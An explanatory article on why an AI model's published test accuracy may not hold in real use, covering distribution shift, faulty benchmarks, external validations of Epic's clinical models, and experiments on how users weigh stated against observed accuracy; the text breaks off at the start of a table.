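# When an AI's stated accuracy does not hold for the cases its users face

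## What a test accuracy measures and when it stops applying

An AI model's accuracy is the share of cases it gets right. Developers usually measure it before release by running the model on cases whose right answers they already know, and they publish the result as a percentage. Hospitals, banks and private users then apply the model to their own cases. If those cases differ from the ones in the test, the percentage can be a poor forecast of how often the model will be right in use, even if it was correct for the test. Machine learning researchers have measured how far accuracy falls when the cases differ. Human-computer interaction researchers have studied whether users notice the fall, how much the published percentage continues to influence them, and whether a warning helps. Most of the experiments with people date from 2019 to 2024 and used simple classifiers, which are models that sort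 cases into a few categories.

To build such a classifier, developers collect cases with known correct answers and split them in two. An algorithm fits the model to one part, the *training data*, by adjusting the model so that its predictions match the known answers as closely as possible. Because a model can do well on training cases by memorising them, the developers keep the other part, the *held-out data*, away from the model until the fitting is over. The test accuracy is the fraction of held-out cases that the model predicts correctly.

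A test accuracy is an average over a sample, used to estimate accuracy over a larger population. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, distinguishes the average error on the available data from the expected error over the whole population that the data came from. Developers can hardly ever collect the whole population, so they rely on the sample, and the resulting estimate applies only to that population. If a model is right on 90% of held-out X-rays from one hospital, the 90% applies to patients like that hospital's, X-rayed on similar machines. Even for those patients, the model could be right on 99% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones.

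Users typically hear very little of this. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked laypeople to predict, with a model's help, whether a speed-dating participant would want to see their date again. Most were told that the researchers had evaluated the model on "a large data set of speed dating participants" and what percentage it got right. The *stated accuracy* is that percentage, and the *observed accuracy* is the percentage the model gets right on the cases a user sees. Yin and colleagues point out that people deciding how far to trust a model often have only its stated accuracy, a limited number of observed predictions, and their own knowledge of the subject.

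### How the cases can change

*Distribution shift* means any difference between the population of cases on which developers trained and tested a model and the population on which people use it. *Shift Happens* (2021), a paper on adjusting classifiers after a shift, defines it as a change in the joint probability of the input X and the correct answer Y: P_old(X, Y) ≠ P_new(X, Y). This joint probability factors as P(X) × P(Y | X) or as P(Y) × P(X | Y), and the usual kinds of shift change one of these factors.

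In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs P(X) changes, but the relation between input and correct answer, P(Y | X), stays the same. The textbook's example is a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then used on cartoons. The correct labels are the same, but the training data included no cartoons. The textbook also describes a startup that wanted a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the company took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly, because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and much else unrelated to the disease. The sick and healthy men who would take the test in practice would not have differed in those ways.

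*Label shift*, also called prior probability shift, is a change in how often each outcome occurs, P(Y), while the mix of cases within each outcome stays the same. A change in disease prevalence is the standard example. Suppose a model recognises 60% of sick patients and 95% of healthy ones. On a test set in which 10% of patients are sick, its accuracy is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 95% = 91.5%. In a specialist clinic where half the patients are sick, its accuracy is 77.5%. The model still recognises the same percentage of each group, but more of the clinic's patients are sick, and those are the patients it more often gets wrong.

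The relation P(Y | X) can change too, and the textbook calls this *concept shift*. Americans use different words for soft drinks in different regions, so a translation that is right in one state is odd in another. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* describes a more serious case: a model that learned to predict deaths from COVID-19 on patients from before vaccination would badly overestimate the risk afterwards. (The paper files this under "data shift", and the vocabulary in this field is not uniform. If vaccination is missing from the model's inputs, though, then what has changed is how often patients with the same inputs die.)

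Which kind of change dominates seems to depend on the data. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied tabular data, meaning rows and columns such as census records. For 169 pairs of places or periods between which accuracy dropped by more than 8 percentage points, they estimated how much of each drop came from changed inputs and how much from a changed relation between inputs and correct answers. The changed relation accounted for over half of the drop in 87.2% of the pairs according to the paper's detailed count, or 80% according to its introduction. They suspect that missing variables are the cause, since two people with identical census entries in California and Puerto Rico live in different economies. They expect the problem to be rarer with images and text, where the input usually contains most of the information needed for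 the answer.

A changed relation is also the hardest kind of shift to detect. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, write that covariate shift is the only kind anyone can identify when nobody supplies correct answers during use. This slightly overstates the limit, because the textbook gives a method for estimating new outcome frequencies from the model's own predictions, provided that nothing else has changed. But their point clearly holds for a pure change in the relation. In the textbook's extreme case, the labels "cat" and "dog" swap overnight while the pictures stay the same, so inspecting the pictures could not reveal the change. Ginsberg and colleagues also note that many shifts do no harm. Engineers often build a model so that certain changes, such as where in the picture an object sits, don't affect its predictions.

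### What a mixture of cases does to accuracy

In practice a user is likely to meet a mixture. Some cases resemble the training and test data (*in-distribution*) and some do not (*out-of-distribution*). If q is the share of out-of-distribution cases, then

accuracy in use = (1 − q) × in-distribution accuracy + q × out-of-distribution accuracy

Suppose a hypothetical model has a stated accuracy of 90%, which holds for in-distribution cases, but is only 60% accurate on other cases. If those other cases make up 40% of the cases in use (q = 0.4), its accuracy in use is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%. Measured drops in accuracy vary a great deal from system to system.

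Now add a user who is right 70% of the time alone, on both sorts of case. Out of 100 cases, 60 are in-distribution and 40 are not, and the user could adopt any of these policies:

| Policy | Correct, of 60 in-distribution | Correct, of 40 out-of-distribution | Correct, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the model | 54 | 24 | 78 |
| Never follow it | 42 | 28 | 70 |
| Follow it only in-distribution | 54 | 28 | 82 |

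The best policy is to follow the model where it is good and ignore it elsewhere. Compared with that policy, a user who keeps trusting the model everywhere gets 4 more cases in 100 wrong, and a user who learns that the 90% does not hold and stops using the model altogether gets 12 more wrong. Always following the model is better than never following it only if 90 − 30q is greater than 70, where q is the share of cases that are out-of-distribution. That is true when q is less than two thirds.

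The 82% also assumes that the user can tell the two sorts of case apart. Overriding the model on an out-of-distribution case raises expected accuracy by 10 percentage points (from 60% to 70%), but overriding it on an in-distribution case by mistake lowers it by 20. Overriding the model on suspicion therefore raises overall accuracy only if more than two thirds of the suspected cases really are out-of-distribution. These calculations also treat all errors as equally serious, which they are not in medicine, for example.

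### Other reasons why a stated accuracy can mislead

A drop in accuracy between the test and real use can have causes other than distribution shift. The simplest is a false claim, as when a vendor measures 80% and advertises 90%, or runs the test many times and publishes the best run. Shift can cause a drop even when the claim is true. Yin and colleagues trained four models whose accuracies on 500 held-out speed daters were 60%, 70%, 90% and 95%, then picked forty events for which all four made the same predictions. Participants who read one of these figures read a true one, but the four models were equally accurate on those forty events.

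The test itself may also be faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems on which AI developers long compared their models; a model passes a problem if its code passes a set of automated tests. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so correct solutions failed. Faults like this lower scores. OpenAI also found a fault that raises them. Every leading model it probed could reproduce, for some problems, either the original fix or details of the problem statement word for word, which means the material had leaked into the training data. The two errors don't cancel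 out. If the faulty problems, about 82 of the 500, were all unsolvable, a model that solved every sound problem would score about 84%, and a higher score would be evidence of leakage more than of skill.

At the time, OpenAI advised switching to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. In a later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were also broken, and it withdrew the advice. Some of those tasks had tests that checked too little, so incomplete fixes passed. A fault like this makes the score wrong even for the cases in the test, whereas under distribution shift the score is still right for those cases.

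Measured accuracy can also differ from true accuracy by chance. Even without any shift, a model with a true accuracy of 90% will get 16 or fewer out of 20 cases right about 13% of the time. The standard error of a measured accuracy p on n independent cases is √(p(1 − p)/n), which at 90% is 6.7 percentage points for 20 cases and 1.3 for 500. In a 2026 report on this kind of uncertainty, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, which the news site ExecutiveGov summarizes as performance across a broader population of similar questions. NIST observes that evaluators, who often report a plain average, may not make clear which of the two they mean. It also tested a statistical model that estimates how hard each question is, using 22 language models and three benchmarks.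 Better statistics and larger samples help with chance but not with shift, because "similar questions" are still questions of the same sort. For example, testing a model on fifty thousand photographs leaves its accuracy on cartoons as uncertain as before.

### Measuring how far people follow a model

Whether a misleading figure does any damage depends on what people do with the model's output. *Reliance* is how far a person's final decisions follow the system. *Overreliance* is following it when it is wrong. Experimenters usually have participants answer first, then show them the model's answer, then let them revise. Yin and colleagues computed two quantities from this:

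- agreement fraction = tasks on which the final answer matches the model's ÷ all tasks
- switch fraction = tasks on which the person first disagreed and then changed to the model's answer ÷ all tasks on which the person first disagreed

The agreement fraction is easier to misread than the switch fraction, because a user and a model that are both often right will often agree anyway. If the tasks in the example above are yes-or-no questions and the user's errors are independent of the model's, a user who ignores the model will still match it on 61% of tasks. The switch fraction for this user is correctly zero. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) treats switching as the stricter measure for this reason. *Why not both?* (2023) provides some direct evidence that people can agree with a model without relying on it much. On 29% of the trials where person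 and model agreed, participants rated their own reliance below 3 on a 7-point scale.

Neither fraction measures whether the user was right to follow the model. In the example, the user who follows the model only in-distribution has a switch fraction of about 53% and gets 82% of the tasks right. A user who switches on a random 53% of disagreements has the same switch fraction but gets 74% right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) makes this criticism in a review of 22 experiments, eight of which reported an agreement fraction and eight a switch fraction. Newer studies often measure helpful and harmful reliance separately. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) measures how often people switched when they started out wrong and the model was right, and how often they kept their answer when they started out right and the model was wrong. These measures require the person's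 initial answer, which all but a few of the experiments in the review collected. People at work often see the model's output first, so there is no initial answer to compare with.

People's trust in the model is only loosely tied to their behaviour, though it would be much easier to ask about. Trust is an attitude, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a trust questionnaire correlated with how often they followed the AI's advice at r = 0.425, which accounts for 18% of the variation. The paper also reports negative correlations within its separate explanation conditions, which are hard to reconcile with the overall figure.

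*Adjust for Trust* (2025) found a much closer connection: reported trust correlated with the rate of switching at 0.80 to 0.95, depending on the task. Part of the difference is probably due to the method, because the researchers averaged all interactions at each level of trust before correlating them, which hides differences between individuals. The result is still good evidence that people who report more trust follow more, on average. But the correlation with overreliance was lower, between 0.50 and 0.78, and low trust was associated with rejecting correct advice. So you can't tell from a high trust score whether a user is following a good model or is still following a bad one, perhaps because of *anchoring* (giving the initial figure more weight than the evidence they have seen since justifies). Raees and Papangelis add that some people have to rely on a system they don't trust much.

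## How much accuracy falls between the test and real use

Measured drops in accuracy range from zero to about 60 percentage points, depending largely on what changes between the test and real use. In some studies, only the cases change. In others, the cases stay the same, but ordinary people describe them to the model, or a stricter judge decides whether the output is good enough.

### Different cases

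Accuracy can fall even when the only change is a new test built the same way as the old one. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new tests for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images that researchers had used to compare classifiers for almost ten years. They drew new images from the same sources and followed the original labelling instructions, collecting 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They then ran a decade's worth of models on the old and new tests, and every model did worse on the new one. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, an influential early network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. On CIFAR-10, the best model lost 2.9 points (98.4% to 95.5%), while a much older method lost 12.5.

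Chance can't explain this drop, since the margin of error with 10,000 images is about one point. Tuning doesn't seem to explain it either. Developers had adjusted their models against the same test images for years, which might have inflated the old scores, but the newest models, which came out of the most tuning, lost the least accuracy. (This argument would miss a tuning effect that was equally large for every model.) Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. When they built a test from only the easiest of their candidate images, they recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly. A seemingly minor decision about which images to keep therefore changed accuracy by about 11 points, even though the researchers were trying to change nothing.

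Accuracy can fall much further when users' cases differ more from the test cases. Piratla (2023), in *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild*, cites measurements from 2021 in which speech recognition systems got 4% of words wrong for speakers with American accents and 11% to 55% for speakers with Indian accents.

The best-documented medical example is a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Epic Systems, a large US vendor of health-record software, released it in 2018. The model scores each hospital patient's risk every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Epic reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) rather than an accuracy. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it. Random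 scoring would get 0.5, and a perfect model would get 1.

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays, in which its AUROC was 0.63. Chance is 0.5, so the model's advantage over chance was at most half of what Epic had reported. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* adds that the model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five. Only 12% of those patients had sepsis, so doctors would have had to examine about eight of them to find one case.

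Distribution shift explains only part of this gap, because Epic and the Michigan researchers also counted different things. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the one US health authorities use, and they discarded the model's scores for patients whom a clinician had started to treat before the alert. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over the onset and timing of sepsis. The timing matters because the model used antibiotics as an input. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order can raise the score without giving the doctor any new information. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study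 in which the model could not separate high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began.

Location makes a difference too. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, collected 22 studies of Epic's models by outside researchers. Such a study is an *external validation*: it measures a model on data from a site, period or population that did not supply the training data. One of the 22 covered nine hospitals in a single network, and the sepsis model's AUROC there ran from 0.54 to 0.72. Epic's other models did not all do as badly:

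| What the model predicts | AUROC from Epic | Pooled AUROC from outside studies | Lowest and highest outside result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care transfer or death on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63, 0.85 |
| Sepsis (version 1) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54, 0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51, 0.76 |
| Death, for planning end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71, 0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58, 0.65 |

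The first model roughly kept its stated figure on average, though not everywhere, and the readmission model exceeded its stated figure at one hospital. For three of the models (sepsis, readmission and end of life), Patel and colleagues find that Epic's confidence interval lies wholly above the pooled one. The two readmission intervals are so close that they touch when rounded to two decimals. The pooled averages may also be too high, because researchers may be less likely to publish unfavourable results.

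The end-of-life model's accuracy varied with the patients it was tested on. Its AUROC was 0.82 in a study of 215,731 adults aged 65 or over, but 0.73 and 0.71 in two studies of cancer patients. This is probably partly because a model can do well in a mixed population by ranking the very ill above the fairly healthy, and few patients are so easy to rank against each other when they all have cancer.

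AUROC also can't show a drop in accuracy that comes from a change in how common the condition is (a label shift), because it compares patients who have the condition with patients who don't. Such a change does affect the share of alerts that are right. In the 2021 Michigan study, 6.6% of stays involved sepsis, and the model flagged 33% of those and 17% of the others, so 12% of its alerts were right. If sepsis occurred in 4.9% of stays and the model flagged the same percentages, 9% of its alerts would be right. The results of a later evaluation at Michigan were close to this. The rate of sepsis was 4.9%, the AUROC was almost the same (0.62) and 8% of alerts were right.

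Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022, and its stated accuracy has held up so far. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, and the four systems measured 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92. Version 1 ran silently on the same patients and scored between 0.65 and 0.84.

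Several things favoured version 2, however. All four health systems had fine-tuned it on their own past patients, so the test cases resembled the training cases much more than they had for version 1, and nobody can tell from this study how well the untuned model would have done. Version 2 was also trained on the Sepsis-3 criteria, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, and Wong and colleagues used the same criteria to judge it. They followed Epic's advice to leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour and had no blood count yet, which removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. Finally, staff saw the alerts, and an alert might prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that count as evidence of infection under Sepsis-3, which would make the alert look right. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small, because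 recorded sepsis rates stayed the same as before.

Even with all this help, when the researchers set the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. As of August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using version 1.

### Different people supplying the input

The sepsis model takes its inputs from the patient's record, whereas a chatbot depends on what somebody types. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much that matters. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about a person with symptoms at home and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions relevant to each scenario. The researchers gave the complete scenarios to three language models: GPT-4o,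 Llama 3 and Command R+. Between August and October 2024 they also put the scenarios to 1,298 members of the UK public. Some participants consulted one of the three models, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted health websites.

On their own, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. Participants who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants who consulted them did so at most 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group.

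A relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of the transcripts, depending on the model. So about 26 percentage points of accuracy were lost before the model mentioned a relevant condition, and at least another 34 were lost afterwards. The first loss was partly due to users leaving out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message contained only part of the necessary information, and in 9 of those 16 the user never mentioned further symptoms. The models also contributed. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly advised to seek emergency care and the other was advised to lie down in a dark room.

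The second loss happened when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants then listed as their answer, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

Only the first loss is a distribution shift. The models did worse on fragments written by laypeople than on complete case histories. The second loss occurred when users saw the correct answer on the screen but didn't adopt it, which is the opposite of overreliance.

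The 60-point gap may also exaggerate the problem somewhat. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, so longer answers could have given the models an advantage over participants, who listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The gap was much smaller on the course-of-action question, which allowed only one answer, and for Llama 3 it was not statistically significant. The participants were also healthy people reading about invented patients, and the models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether users would benefit.

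### A different standard of success

In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, kept the cases and the models' answers the same and changed only how the answers were judged. It took five language models' attempts at the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, which come from real open-source projects. In these projects, maintainers decide whether to merge a proposed change into the code. METR paid four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written changes, nearly all of which had passed the benchmark's automated tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

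Maintainers are not always consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted. They accepted only 68% of those. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets a score of 50%. After this correction, the models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than their scores on the automated tests, compared with 35 points before it. The correction could be slightly unfair to the models, because METR concedes that reviewers may have recognised some of the old human changes.

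This gap comes from a mismatch of measures, not a distribution shift, because the same change to the same program passes by one standard and fails by the other. The measure is therefore what needs fixing. Describing the new standard as a change in the relation between input and correct answer is possible, but it would obscure this. Collecting more recent or more varied programming problems would not close the gap as long as developers still used automated tests to judge success.

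Maintainers rejected some working code because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. They rejected other changes because they broke other code or didn't solve the problem, which means that the automated tests had missed a real fault. METR does not regard these rejections as evidence of a fixed limit on what the models can do. Each model had a single attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, and better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR found signs that the gap was growing with newer models, but the trend largely disappeared when it looked only at models that had been the best of their time.

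METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the automated tests. It checked this on failed changes to 27 problems and found one problem whose tests had rejected a valid solution. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark, however, found many problems whose tests reject correct solutions. The two results are compatible, since OpenAI had selected problems that a strong model often failed, and a bad solution can fail a faulty test too. But if the tests reject more good code than METR assumed, the true gap is smaller than 24 points.

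The sepsis studies contain a similar mismatch. Wong and colleagues mostly treated a patient's whole encounter as one case, but they also treated each 15-minute score as a case and checked whether sepsis followed at any time during the stay. At Emory Healthcare, one of their four sites, the AUROC of version 2 was 0.90 per encounter and 0.76 per score. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* points out that many researchers report results per patient. A nurse responding to a single alert might care more about the per-score figure.

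### Predicting the drop

To forecast a model's accuracy on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar cases, you need its accuracy on the unfamiliar ones, which the original test doesn't supply. Recht and colleagues found that it at least supplied a good clue. Their ranking of models hardly changed between the old and new tests, and the new accuracies fell close to a straight line. For ImageNet the line was

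new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%

A model with an original accuracy of 78.3% should therefore get 66.7% on the new test, and ResNet-152, which had that original score, got 67.0%. Because the slope is greater than 1, a gain of one point on the old test went with a gain of slightly more than one point on the new one. Someone could thus have trusted the old test to choose between two models, but not to tell them how often the chosen model would be right. The line doesn't help much with that either, because Recht and colleagues could only draw it after they had collected and labelled the new images. On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69, so a line from one pair of tests can't be applied to another.

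In 2021 Miller and colleagues argued that in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy commonly have a strong linear relationship across many models, a pattern now known as "accuracy on the line". Liu and colleagues tested this on tabular data in 2023, using 22 algorithms with 200 configurations each. For every shift they computed R², the share of the variation in accuracy after the shift that a linear fit to the original accuracies explains. The table shows R² alongside the share of a single well-tuned model's accuracy drop that they attributed to a change in the relationship between inputs and correct answers.

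| Shift | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to a changed relation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, younger to older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |
| Public health coverage, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health coverage, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |

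The line fits well when mainly the inputs change and poorly when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. For traffic accidents, a model's accuracy in California was almost no guide to its accuracy in Oregon, so even the ranking of models was unreliable. The share of the drop due to a changed relation is at best a rough indicator of fit, because the taxi data have the highest share but only a middling fit. Accuracy can drop substantially even when the line fits well. It fell 11 points in the shift from younger to older people, which the researchers constructed artificially because few of the natural shifts they studied came mainly from changed inputs.

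The finding that changes in the relation are the most common kind comes from five datasets of census and traffic records. It covers only large drops in accuracy, so the mix could differ for milder shifts. It probably doesn't carry over to photographs, where Recht and colleagues found their nearly straight lines.

Test scores were a poor guide even to which cases would go badly when different people supplied the input. Bean and colleagues took 236 questions from a medical exam benchmark, matched them to their ten scenarios, and compared the models' scores with those of the people using them. The two were largely uncorrelated, and in several cases a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. The researchers then replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient, and these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time,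 far more often than real people. If simulated scores had perfectly predicted real participants' scores on each scenario, a regression of one on the other would have had a slope of 1. For naming conditions, the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01 for the three models. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, but they give no sign that simulated scores predicted which scenarios real people would get wrong.

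## What people do when told one accuracy and shown another

If users can't tell from a test score how accurate a model will be on their own cases, they could keep track of how often it is right. They would then have to decide how much weight to give the stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed. In 2019 Yin and colleagues ran three large experiments on how people weigh the two.

The participants were US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They predicted whether a speed dater would want a second date, based on the dater's age, field of study and similar details, what the dater valued in a partner, and how the dater had rated the other person on qualities such as sincerity. They could change their answer after seeing the model's yes-or-no prediction. Everyone did forty tasks in two phases of twenty. Between the phases, a screen showed participants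 their own accuracy and the model's on the first twenty tasks, but they never learned the right answer to any single task. The model's stated accuracy appeared with every prediction in both phases.

The models were small classifiers, such as a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote) and a neural network with three hidden layers.

### Three experiments

The first experiment had 1,994 participants. Some read that the model's accuracy was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, and the rest read no figure. All saw the same predictions, and the feedback screen always gave the model's accuracy as 80%. Any difference in behavior between the groups therefore had to come from the stated figure or from chance.

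Before the feedback screen, people who had read that the model's accuracy was 90% or 95% followed it more than people who had read 60%, 70% or no figure. There was little difference within each of these two clusters. The stated figure accounted for 6.1% of the variation (η² = 0.061) in how often people switched to the model's answer (the switch fraction). The rest of the variation came mostly from differences between individuals.

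After the feedback screen, the effect remained but was smaller, at η² = 0.014. The differences between the groups shrank by about half, but η² fell by about three quarters because it is built from squared differences. There was no longer a detectable difference in behavior between people who had read 70% and those who had read 90% or 95%. Most of the remaining contrasts were between 60% and the two highest figures.

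Yin and colleagues also varied the pay. Half the participants got a flat $1.50, and the other half could earn up to $4 more for correct final answers. The bonus made no detectable difference in either phase.

Perhaps a stated accuracy of 60% or 70% worked like no figure at all because people assume a similar accuracy when they aren't given one. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) had 377 participants estimate from photographs how likely it was that a person was over 21. Participants then saw an AI's recommendation and could revise their estimates. One group had read how accurate the AI was and how its developers had trained it, and the other had no accuracy information. In both groups, people hardly changed their estimates when the AI confirmed a firm opinion and changed them most when it contradicted one. But the experiment did not compare a high figure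 with a low one, so it can't show whether a high figure would have changed anything.

In the second experiment, Yin and colleagues also varied the observed accuracy. They recruited 757 new people and told them the model's accuracy was either 60% or 90%. For some, the model was right on 11 of the first 20 tasks (55%), and for the others it was right on all 20. Before feedback, people told 90% followed the model more than people told 60% in both groups. After feedback, this difference persisted among those who had seen the model get all 20 tasks right, but was no longer detectable among those who had seen it get 11 right (p = 0.515 for the switch fraction).

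The third experiment had 1,042 participants and combined two stated accuracies (50% and 90%) with three observed ones (55%, 80% and 100%). Everyone saw the same predictions in the second phase, so Yin and colleagues could compare people who had observed different accuracies, which the earlier designs did not allow. Observed accuracy had a clear effect whichever stated accuracy people had read. Stated accuracy also had an effect, even among people who had observed 55%.

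That last result seems to conflict with the second experiment. Yin and colleagues suspect this is because the stated figures were further apart, by 40 points instead of 30, which would make a small effect easier to detect. This is plausible, since a non-significant result does not rule out a difference, and the second experiment averaged fewer than 200 people per group. The 50% figure may also have had a particular effect, because it is the accuracy of a coin toss on a yes-or-no question, so people who read it had more or less been told to ignore the model.

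### Comparing the model with oneself

Yin and colleagues then looked at how people's reliance changed from the first phase to the second. They had not planned this analysis to test a hypothesis, so it is weaker evidence than the experiments themselves.

In the first experiment, people's final answers matched the model's more often in the second phase in every group, even among those who had read that the model was 95% accurate and then seen an accuracy of 80%. The switch fraction also rose in every group, although the rise was not statistically significant in three of the four groups with a stated accuracy of 90% or 95%.

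A better explanation seems to be that people compared the model with themselves. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants (3.4%) were at least as accurate as the model in the first phase. The feedback screen showed the others that the model was more accurate than they were. Someone who had expected the model to be 95% accurate still had good reason to follow it more often after learning that it was 80% accurate and they were, say, 60% accurate.

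People could be comparing their own score with either the model's stated accuracy or its observed accuracy. To tell which, Yin and colleagues looked at people whose own accuracy fell between a low stated accuracy and the observed 80%. Someone who scored 70% and was told the model was 60% accurate should follow it less if they compare themselves with the stated figure, and more if they compare themselves with the observed one. Among the 146 such people who were told 60%, the switch fraction rose by 15 percentage points in the low-pay group and 11 in the high-pay group. It rose more among those told 70%, by about 22 points, but there were only 30 of them and the result was not significant.

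Every participant saw the feedback screen, so there is no comparison group for measuring how much reliance would have risen without it, for example because people got tired and stopped thinking for themselves. Fatigue can't fully explain the rise, though, because the number on the screen made a clear difference to reliance in the third experiment.

Some people in the second experiment did not fit the self-comparison account. They had read that the model's accuracy was 90%, had seen it get 55%, and had done even worse themselves. They should therefore have followed the model more in the second phase, but Yin and colleagues found no significant change in any measure. Perhaps people lose some trust in a model when it falls far enough short of its stated accuracy, even if they would gain by following it.

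### Is this anchoring?

Stated accuracy still mattered after people received feedback. This could be anchoring, which means giving the initial figure too much weight, but some lasting effect may be justified. Testing for anchoring requires an estimate of how much a reasonable person would have changed their mind after the same feedback.

The simplest approach is to ask how surprising the observed score would be if the stated accuracy were true. As calculated earlier, a model with a true accuracy of 90% gets 16 or fewer out of 20 right about 13% of the time, so somebody who has read 90% and then sees a score of 16 can reasonably keep some faith in the stated figure. The same model gets 11 or fewer right only about 0.006% of the time, or once in 17,000 tries, so bad luck is a poor explanation for a score of 11.

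Another approach is to pool all the cases. Since the stated accuracies came from 500 held-out speed daters, a stated 90% stands for 450 correct predictions. Adding 11 out of 20 gives 461 out of 520, or 88.7%. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, use a general version of this formula as a benchmark for how people should update their beliefs about an AI:

estimate = (S × p + c) / (S + c + f)

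Here p is the initial estimate, c and f are the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions seen since, and S is the number of earlier cases the initial estimate counts as. The formula gives the 88.7% above when S = 500 and 72.5% when S = 20.

Pooling the new cases with the old ones (S = 500) is right only if nothing has shifted. If the new cases come from a different population, the 500 old ones may be very weak evidence about them, and then 11 out of 20 is nearly all the evidence. So the reasonable estimate depends on how likely you think a shift is.

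This can be worked out with a simple model. Suppose that without a shift the accuracy is exactly 90%, and that after a shift it could be anything from 0 to 100% with equal probability. After a shift, every score from 0 to 20 is then equally likely, so each has a probability of 1/21, or 4.8%. Without a shift, the probability of exactly 16 correct is 9.0%, and the probability of exactly 11 is 0.0053%. A score of 16 is therefore about half as likely after a shift as without one, while a score of 11 is about 900 times as likely. Bayes' rule combines these ratios with the initial probability of a shift:

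| Probability of a shift before seeing any results | Estimated accuracy after 16 of 20 | Estimated accuracy after 11 of 20 |
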